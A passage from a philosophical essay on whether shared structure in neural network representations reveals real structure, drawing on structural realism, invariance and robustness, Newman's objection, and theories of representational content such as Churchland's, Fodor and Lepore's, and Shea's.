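Luty argues that Worrall was wrong to claim Poincaré as a forerunner. Poincaré used "objective" to mean common to thinking beings, which is weaker than existing independently of them. Some of his remarks sound realist, such as the statement that the true relations between real objects are the only reality we can attain. But he explained in a 1905 footnote that he was using "real" there as a synonym for "objective", which supports Luty's reading.

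James Ladyman and Steven French defend the ontic form of structural realism. Bas van Fraassen discusses Ladyman's use of Weyl in a passage reproduced by the web journal Log24 (2002). Quantum mechanics treats particles of the same kind as interchangeable, so on this view only features that stay the same when particles swap places belong to structure. Anything else is "content", which goes beyond what science describes, and an ontic structural realist can drop it altogether. Swapping two units in a network layer also leaves the function the same, but the units are interchangeable in a weaker sense because they have positions in a stored file, and electrons have nothing similar.

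Idealists can also appeal to Weyl. *Hermann Weyl and "First Philosophy"* (Ryckman, 2009) traces how Weyl's geometry drew on transcendental idealism, the tradition from Kant in which the mind contributes the form of experience. Carnap refused to take sides. In the *Aufbau*, he builds a common world from the overlap between different people's experiences and dismisses the question of whether physical objects exist independently of minds. Since realists, idealists and Carnap could all accept the same list of invariants, finding another invariant won't settle their dispute.

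Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, asked which of these positions machine-learning researchers assume. Culcu classified five papers by whether they treat units and features as things in their own right, whether they describe structure as discovered or imposed, and whether discovered structure is empirical or mathematical. Culcu classified three papers as structural idealist and none as structural realist. Of the other two, one treated entities only as nodes in a structure, and the other kept entities but defined them by their positions in the structure.

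This is weak evidence about the field. Culcu chose the five papers from 27 partly because non-specialists could understand them, and was the only person to classify them. Even if 45% of such papers were realist, a random sample of five would contain no realist papers about 5% of the time. None of the five is about convergence between networks, where one would expect to find realists. The paper in which Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis would be an obvious candidate for a realist paper.

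The one classification that Culcu explains in detail is also doubtful. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton says that people want interpretations when a model's formal objective doesn't match their real goals. Culcu takes this as a sign that Lipton regards structure as imposed. But Lipton's claim is about why people want explanations, and a realist could agree with it. An explanation wanted for practical reasons can still describe real structure, just as a map drawn for practical purposes can show a real coastline.

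### Invariants that come from shared conventions

Observers can agree because they all have the same limitations. Most people, for example, see the moon as larger near the horizon, though its image in the eye is no bigger there. Networks can agree for similar reasons. Untrained networks already share some structure, and a training penalty can make separate runs agree.

Analysts can also produce an invariant by adopting the same convention. For example, dividing each coordinate of the four-point pair by its standard deviation makes a equally far from b and c in both representations. The same would happen with any rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes, so the equal distances come from the convention and don't depend on the original lengths.

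However, a convention need not make a result subjective, because we can change the convention and see what stays the same. Talal Debs and Michael Redhead argued in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* (2007) that science can depend on conventional choices and still represent a single real world. For example, whether we call a warm day 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit is a convention. But on both scales, the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice as large as the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius (in Fahrenheit, 36 degrees compared with 18).

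The rescaled rectangle needs the same check. If an analyst repeats the measurement without rescaling, the equal distances disappear, but a, b, d and c are still the corners of a parallelogram. Invariance across a group of analysts is informative only if some of them chose differently, or if somebody varies the choice on purpose.

### Facts about one network's own coordinates

Some facts seem objective without being invariant. Suppose unit 7 in a network has an activation of 0.73 for a certain photograph. Anyone with a copy of the network can check this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such observations are exact and the experiments perfectly reproducible, which is rarely true in the natural sciences. But reordering the units can give unit 7 a different activation without changing any of the network's outputs.

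The difficulty comes from treating a change of observer and a change to the network as the same kind of change. In Weyl's analogy, coordinates belong to the subject, so changing them means changing observers, but a network's coordinates are part of the network itself. Two analysts who open the same file both find an activation of 0.73, so the activation is invariant under a change of analyst. It isn't invariant under function-preserving changes, because they rewrite the file. The activation is therefore an objective fact about one stored network, not about the function it computes.

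Poincaré's second premise, that nobody can observe another person's sensations, does not hold for neural networks, because anyone can inspect a unit's activations. His argument that only relations are communicable therefore gives no reason to ignore a network's individual activations. There is reason to ignore them only when the claim in question is about the function the network computes or about other networks.

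A defender of Nozick could reply that the complete statement is invariant after all. "Unit 7 in the third layer of this file has an activation of 0.73 for this photograph" stays true even if somebody reorders the units in a copy, just as Weyl's complete statement about the vertical line stays true in New Zealand. This is correct, but it weakens the criterion considerably, because almost any truth becomes invariant once we include enough of its circumstances. For example, the truth of "It is raining" varies from place to place until we expand it to "It rained in Oslo at noon on 3 May". Invariance then measures how far a short claim applies beyond the case in which somebody first observed it.

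Even exact measurements don't determine a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts an interpreter already has and on what they want to use the explanation for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety, and the two may also measure precision differently. But once they have chosen a measure and a required level of precision, whether an explanation meets that standard no longer depends on the interpreter.

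### Robustness and independent evidence

In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed robustness as another criterion. A thing is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Early in the twentieth century, for example, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of matter, drawn from phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water and the colour of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, and it was very unlikely that such different methods had all gone wrong in the same way.

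As with analysts, the errors must be independent, and using different equipment doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three methods each have a 10% chance of reporting a feature that isn't there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance of a fault that makes every method report the feature, the chance is at least 5%, and adding more methods with the same weakness won't bring it below that. Wimsatt discussed a case from biology in which a series of mathematical models all implied that natural selection between groups is weak. The models turned out to share simplifying assumptions that produced this result.

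A property can be robust or invariant without being both. The extreme values in a few coordinates of a language model's residual stream are robust, since a statistical test and experiments that moved the coordinates both found them, but they disappear when the stream is rotated. A procedure may also compute an angle that is the same in every coordinate system, even though no other method has confirmed that the angle means anything.

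Training ten sparse autoencoders with different seeds tests whether a feature depends on the seed, but it doesn't provide ten independent detections of the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses this method has already assumed that features are sparse and lie along straight directions. If a network encodes the days of the week around a circle, all ten autoencoders will describe the circle using straight directions, which suit it poorly. An experiment that changes the activations and observes the output provides more independent evidence because it relies on other assumptions, though it provides less if the analyst changes the activations only along directions that a sparse autoencoder found.

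Lopez-Paz's argument about invariance also depends on independence. Language models learn to produce probable text, but Lopez-Paz argues that we should judge truth by invariance across relevant changes of situation. If a training collection repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model will produce it. To believe it, we would also want to hear it from newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias. Their agreement counts as evidence only because they would probably not all make the same mistake. If every newspaper had copied the same encyclopedia, the statement would be invariant across all of them, but the newspapers would add no support beyond the encyclopedia's.

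Lopez-Paz sketches how a language model could apply the test. The model would answer a medical question from the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist, then keep what the answers have in common. Lopez-Paz reports no experiment with this procedure and acknowledges its main weakness, which is that contexts given to one model are not independent sources. The procedure can therefore detect an answer that depends on the wording, but not an error that is repeated throughout the training data.

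### Convergence as evidence about reality

Culcu writes that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. But shared data, shared architecture and shared human categories would also make networks converge, so convergence alone doesn't show that they have discovered real patterns. Realists must also argue that the world itself best explains the convergence.

An example that Lopez-Paz uses for another purpose shows how networks could converge perfectly and still misrepresent how things work. Suppose a cause X₁ produces an effect Y, and Y in turn produces a further effect X₂:

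Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + more noise.

The standard deviations of X₁ and of the noise in Y differ between environments. If both are 1, and the noise in X₂ also has a standard deviation of 1, the best linear prediction of Y is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. Every well-trained model will learn this rule. It has half the squared error of a prediction from X₁ alone, and it implies nothing false about the data the models were trained on. But anyone who reads it as a description of what produces Y will wrongly expect Y to change when X₂ is altered directly.

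Comparing environments can reveal the problem. If the standard deviations of X₁ and of the noise in Y both rise to 3, the best rule for predicting Y from both variables becomes 0.1X₁ + 0.9X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone is still X₁, so only that relation is invariant. If all the training data come from one environment, however, both relations look equally stable. Invariant risk minimization is a training method based on this idea, but Lopez-Paz concedes that there is little evidence it does better than ordinary training.

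Most networks in convergence studies have learned from nearly the same environment. Their photographs show what people chose to photograph, using cameras built for the light that human eyes can see. Captions and web pages describe the same scenes in categories that people find useful. The networks may therefore be converging on regularities in human records. Networks trained on different records, such as simulations of protein folding, might organise their representations differently. If so, the agreement would be real but would not show that there is one best representation of the world.

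This objection is persuasive about the present evidence, but it is too strong if it means that data from human instruments can never be evidence about the world beyond those instruments. The evidence for atoms also came from instruments that people designed to answer their own questions. It was convincing because the instruments worked on different principles, so a single human bias was unlikely to have produced all the results. By the same standard, the origin of the training data matters less than how independent its sources are.

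Captions are a poor second source in this respect, because a caption is a person's description of the picture. Radar images and sound recordings of the same places would be better, since nobody would have categorized them in words first. The test would also need networks with different architectures and, for comparison, an untrained pair of each kind. If the trained networks still represented the same places as similar, and if the relations they shared correctly predicted measurements from a third kind of instrument, structural idealists would have difficulty explaining these results by shared training alone.

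## Whether shared structure fixes shared meaning

A network trained on radar images and one trained on sound recordings might represent different things even if the relations among their representations were all the same. Similarly, a street map and a wiring diagram can have the same pattern of dots and lines, but only the map is about streets. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a representation is about, and they disagree over whether structure alone can determine content.

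### Comparing concepts across different neurons

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a neural state gets its meaning from its position in the space of possible activations, where states with similar meanings lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that two positions can be compared only if they belong to the same space. Two brains have different neurons, so comparing their states first requires matching the dimensions that mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

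Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match as long as the distances between points are the same. They listed the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlated the two lists. This is RSA using the distances instead of their ranks.

The experiment used small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received light measurements of 627 samples, encoded in four ways. These encodings were likened to the sense organs of different species.

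| Encoding | What the network received | Correlation of input distances with the "real" encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings across the visible spectrum | 1 |
| Gaussian | The same readings, each spread over five units | Nearly 1 |
| Binary | The same readings as binary numbers | About 0.6 |
| Sequential | Only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627 | Close to 0 |

For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units. Distances in any two networks with the same encoding correlated above 0.87. Between networks with different encodings, correlations were above 0.8 for the real, Gaussian and binary encodings and somewhat lower for the sequential one.

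A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that used the same encoding agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. Distances between hidden activations had an average correlation with input distances of only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

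These results answer the narrow objection that nobody can compare networks with different units. The evidence about different "senses" is weaker. Three of the encodings were already similar, so the sequential encoding was the main test. But the list was sorted by colour, so a sample's number was a good clue to its category. Even so, the correlation between real and sequential networks fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained these networks for less time.

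The shared labels may also explain much of the agreement. If every network put each colour's samples in a tight cluster, with the clusters about equally far apart, the correlations would be close to 1. The same would happen if the five groups were based on something other than colour, such as brand of paint. The method also pairs points by stimulus, so it assumes which point in one network corresponds to which in the other.

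### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Churchland called the colour experiment a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but they had asked how people with different beliefs can share a concept. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of a neuron, while a dimension of a semantic space is a property such as hardness, so similarity in one space doesn't guarantee similarity in the other.

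In one of their examples, a person locates the concept ROCK by hardness, colour and weight. A second person uses the same three dimensions plus animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two concepts match on every dimension they share, but it would be odd to call them similar.

This is a good argument against Churchland's suggestion to compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is less effective against a correlation of distances, because the extra dimension changes how far ROCK is from TURTLE. But we can't determine from the correlation how much two people can disagree and still share a concept. For example, one person may know roughly how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another may never have heard of Guadalajara. In *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, Calvo Garzón (2003) argues that the colour experiments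 can't help with such differences in background knowledge.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) offers a compromise called correspondence. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but it corresponds to her concept of an alligator if that concept plays the more similar role among her other concepts. Correspondence requires more than similarity, but it doesn't require John and Joan to believe all the same things about alligators.

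### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had already raised a more general difficulty in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He was criticizing an early form of structural realism in Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which held that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Under Newman's definition, a set A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if one can pair off their members so that R holds between members of A exactly when S holds between their partners in B.

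Now take any set B with a relation S, and any set A with the same number of members. Choose any one-to-one pairing f from A to B, and define R by the rule

R(x, y) holds exactly when S(f(x), f(y)) holds.

A with R then has the same structure as B with S. For example, in the first version of the four-point representation, a and c are nearest neighbours, and so are b and d. We can pair a, b, c and d with a spoon, a cloud, the number 9 and Portugal respectively, and define R to hold between the spoon and the number 9, and between the cloud and Portugal. These four things then have the same structure under R as the four points have under "is the nearest neighbour of".

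If we know only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know almost nothing except how many things the world contains. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, point out that everything else Russell allowed us to know would then follow from logic and the number of objects. Given that number, we would not need experiments to learn whether matter consists of atoms.

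Newman anticipated the objection that R is a fake relation because it is only a list of pairs. Suppose four objects have the names a, α, β and γ, and a list links a to each of the others. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links exactly the same pairs, and it isn't just a list. Newman thought that counting only important relations wouldn't help, because he saw no way to judge the importance of relations when all we know about them is which objects they link. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as what it is for two events to be close together in space, time or causation. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, describes the challenge as a dilemma in which the claim that we know only structure is either trivial or false.

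The objection doesn't affect comparisons between two networks. A CKA score concerns a particular relation, the inner products between activations for chosen inputs, and it can be low. The objection applies when someone infers from a high score that the networks have captured the structure of reality. Unless they specify a relation among real things, they could say the same of an untrained network.

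### Which relations to admit

One reply is to admit only natural relations, those that reflect real similarities and differences between things. "Is heavier than" is a better candidate than "has a name from a different alphabet". To use this reply, a study of networks has to choose the relation in advance and measure it independently of the network. Khaous and Wisniewski did this when they compared speech models with the measured resonances of vowels. However, the researcher still decides that resonances are the right thing to measure.

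The philosophers Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi tried to avoid restricting the relations in structural claims by strengthening the claims with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if one also restricts the relations, so structural realists may need natural properties.

Another reply is to admit only causal relations. To show that the distance between two activation vectors stands for a difference in hue, a researcher would change an object's hue while keeping its shape and brightness the same, and check that the representation moves as predicted. A correlation across photographs would not be enough, because hue may vary with other properties. Appealing to causes may not fully remove the difficulty, though. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception*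 (2013) argues that a generalised form of the objection challenges every theory that explains perception by its causes.

### Structures that map onto themselves

Even when we know the relation, the structure may not determine which point stands for which thing. Suppose the four points represent four lamps, with size on the horizontal axis and brightness on the vertical axis, and the distances between the points match the differences between the lamps. Four of the 24 ways to assign the points to the lamps preserve every distance.

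| Assignment | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | small, dim | large, dim | small, bright | large, bright |
| Left and right swapped | large, dim | small, dim | large, bright | small, bright |
| Top and bottom swapped | small, bright | large, bright | small, dim | large, dim |
| Both swapped | large, bright | small, bright | large, dim | small, dim |

Someone who knows only the distances has no reason to prefer the first row. In general, if an assignment f fits and g is a symmetry of the structure, then applying g first and f second also fits, so there are as many assignments that fit as there are symmetries. Doubling the vertical coordinate turns the rectangle into a square, which has eight symmetries, and then even size and brightness can swap places. Newman's example of four people in a ring, each acquainted only with the two beside them, also has eight symmetries.

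More dimensions don't help by themselves. If ten independent properties each have two values, and every combination occurs, the points are the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional box. Even if all its sides have different lengths, the box has 1,024 symmetries.

Irregularity helps. If nobody makes large, dim lamps, point b disappears, and the remaining triangle, with sides of 1, 2 and 2.24, fits the other three lamps in only one way. Real pictures and texts leave out many combinations and favour others, so exact symmetries should be rare. Near-symmetries can still cause mistakes. The distant fifth input at (100, 0) breaks the rectangle's symmetry, but it is only 0.005 further from d than from b. Left and right stay easy to tell apart, but a small measurement error could hide the difference between top and bottom.

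Goldstone and Rogosky tested how well an irregular structure identifies concepts when measurements are noisy. They scattered points at random on a plane to stand for one person's concepts, then moved each point slightly to create a second person's. Their algorithm used only the distances within each set. It gives every pair of concepts, one from each person, a strength that grows if the two are at similar distances from other concepts that already seem to match. Each pair also weakens other pairs that share one of its concepts.

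With noise of 0.3%, the algorithm matched every concept correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three concepts, 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. Each new concept adds distances that a wrong match would have to fit. With noise of 0.6%, the success rate for fifteen concepts fell to 17%. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a trillion, but the drop shows how little disagreement this algorithm tolerates. Translating text embeddings without paired examples also depends on irregularity, and it works on real models.

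Even if two systems match in only one way, the match doesn't show what either system is about, as Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge. The triangle of lamps matches three villages that are 1, 2 and 2.24 kilometres apart equally well. Goldstone and Rogosky also discuss Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and an exact double there have the same internal states when they think that water is wet, but according to Putnam they are thinking about different liquids.

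### Resemblance that a system uses

Theories of structural representation add a condition about use. A map helps a traveller because the layout of its dots matches the layout of the towns. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, sets out the definition of structural correspondence given by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The v's are internal states, V is a relation between them, H is a relation between things in the world, and f assigns a thing to each state:

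V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds exactly when H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds, for all i and j.

As Newman's argument suggests, structural correspondences are everywhere, so for a structure to count as a representation, its correspondence must also help a system do something.

Whether a system has a structural representation depends on what it means to "use" structure. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the background noise. The relation "50 times faster" between the cell's states then corresponds to the relation "20,000 times higher" between the sounds, and the cricket escapes because the cell is on at the right moments. By a loose definition, this simple detector is a structural representation. Artiga therefore considers a stricter definition, on which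 the system must use the relations between its states as well as the states themselves. A traveller who works out the distance from Paris to Berlin from the gap between two dots on a map meets this condition, but the cricket doesn't.

The stricter definition is awkward for studies of convergence. An image classifier usually processes each picture separately, so the distance between its vectors for a cat and a dog is computed only by the analyst, never by the classifier. In a transformer's attention head, by contrast, inner products between vectors at different positions directly affect the output. A classifier's distances could still count under the loose definition, because nearby vectors tend to lead to similar outputs. This tendency helps explain why the classifier can handle new pictures.

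Stretching the four-point network and adjusting its outgoing weight leaves its outputs unchanged. But the correlation between the original and stretched distances, the measure Laakso and Cottrell proposed, is −0.16. If those distances fixed meaning, the stretch would change what the network's states mean without changing what the network does. On the use view, meaning depends on the weighted sum that the next layer computes, which stays the same. Use also breaks the symmetry, because if the output estimates each lamp's power consumption, a must be the lamp that uses the least power and d the one that uses the most.

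Artiga doubts that any version of the definition identifies a distinctive kind of representation. A loose version includes mere detectors, while a strict version may owe all its explanatory power to the extra conditions. The doubt is reasonable, but researchers don't have to settle it to study whether a network uses a relation between activations. They can change the relation and observe whether the output changes as the proposed correspondence predicts.

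*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) separates two meanings of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that affects behaviour. In the relational sense, it corresponds to something in the world. Duede accepts that a whole network represents its subject, but sees no general reason to believe that its individual units and weights stand for particular parts of that subject.

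### Correlation, error and history

*The Concept of Representation in ML*, published in July 2026, applies Fodor's disjunction problem to the Platonic representation hypothesis. Suppose a certain activation occurs whenever a network sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. If the activation represented whatever causes it, it would represent "dog, or horse in poor light", so the network could never mistake a horse for a dog.

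Similarity measures don't distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers. If two networks both place a badly lit horse among the dogs, their similarity score rises just as it would if both had placed it among the horses. The paper concludes that studies of convergence risk mistaking correlation for representation unless they have a criterion for what determines a representation's content. Without one, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

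In Smith and colleagues' coloured digits, for example, each digit usually appears on a particular background colour, so a network that recognises colours and one that recognises shapes can group the pictures identically. The networks could be distinguished only with pictures where colour and shape conflict, such as a 7 on the background that usually goes with a 3. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism from RSA could explain some of the contradictory findings about whether networks see the way primates do.

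The paper is less convincing when it treats the results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of the disjunction problem. They found chance similarity, which calibration corrects for and more data can reduce, but the disjunction problem concerns real correlations. Two networks with a perfect calibrated score could still share the horse mistake.

One response, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped develop, is that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that its history gives it this function. A frog's brain state would represent flies, for instance, because responding to flies helped the frog's ancestors survive. Donald Davidson raised a difficulty for such theories by imagining that lightning in a swamp creates an exact copy of a person, with the same internal organisation but no history. Shea accepts that this "Swampman" would have no settled content at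 first, but holds that it could acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from success and failure.

Training gives neural networks a history of this kind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends that researchers identify which internal states carry content, how later parts of the network use them, and how they contribute to success and failure on a task. On this approach, content depends on the objective as well as on structure. If each of the five colours in the colour experiment always came from a different pigment, a network trained to name colours and one trained to name pigments could be exactly identical, since both would be trained on the same inputs and the same five output codes. Only facts outside the networks, such as what the labels recorded and what people did with the answers, could make one network represent colours and the other pigments.

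This example also gives some support to an objection by the philosopher Frances Egan, which Shea disputes in a 2019 reply to critics. Egan argues that Shea's theory has an unacknowledged pragmatic element, so that content depends partly on the interests of whoever is explaining the system. Shea could answer that the purpose of the training is a fact about the network's history and doesn't depend on who studies it later. But a pretrained network often has several users with different purposes, and its history may then fit more than one description.

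The choice is harder for language models, because their initial training rewards them for predicting text. One could say that their states have the function of tracking words, or of tracking the cities and animals that the words describe, if that is how the models succeed. A researcher could test the second description by altering the activations that supposedly represent a city's location and checking whether the model's answers about distances, time zones and neighbouring countries all change to fit the new location.
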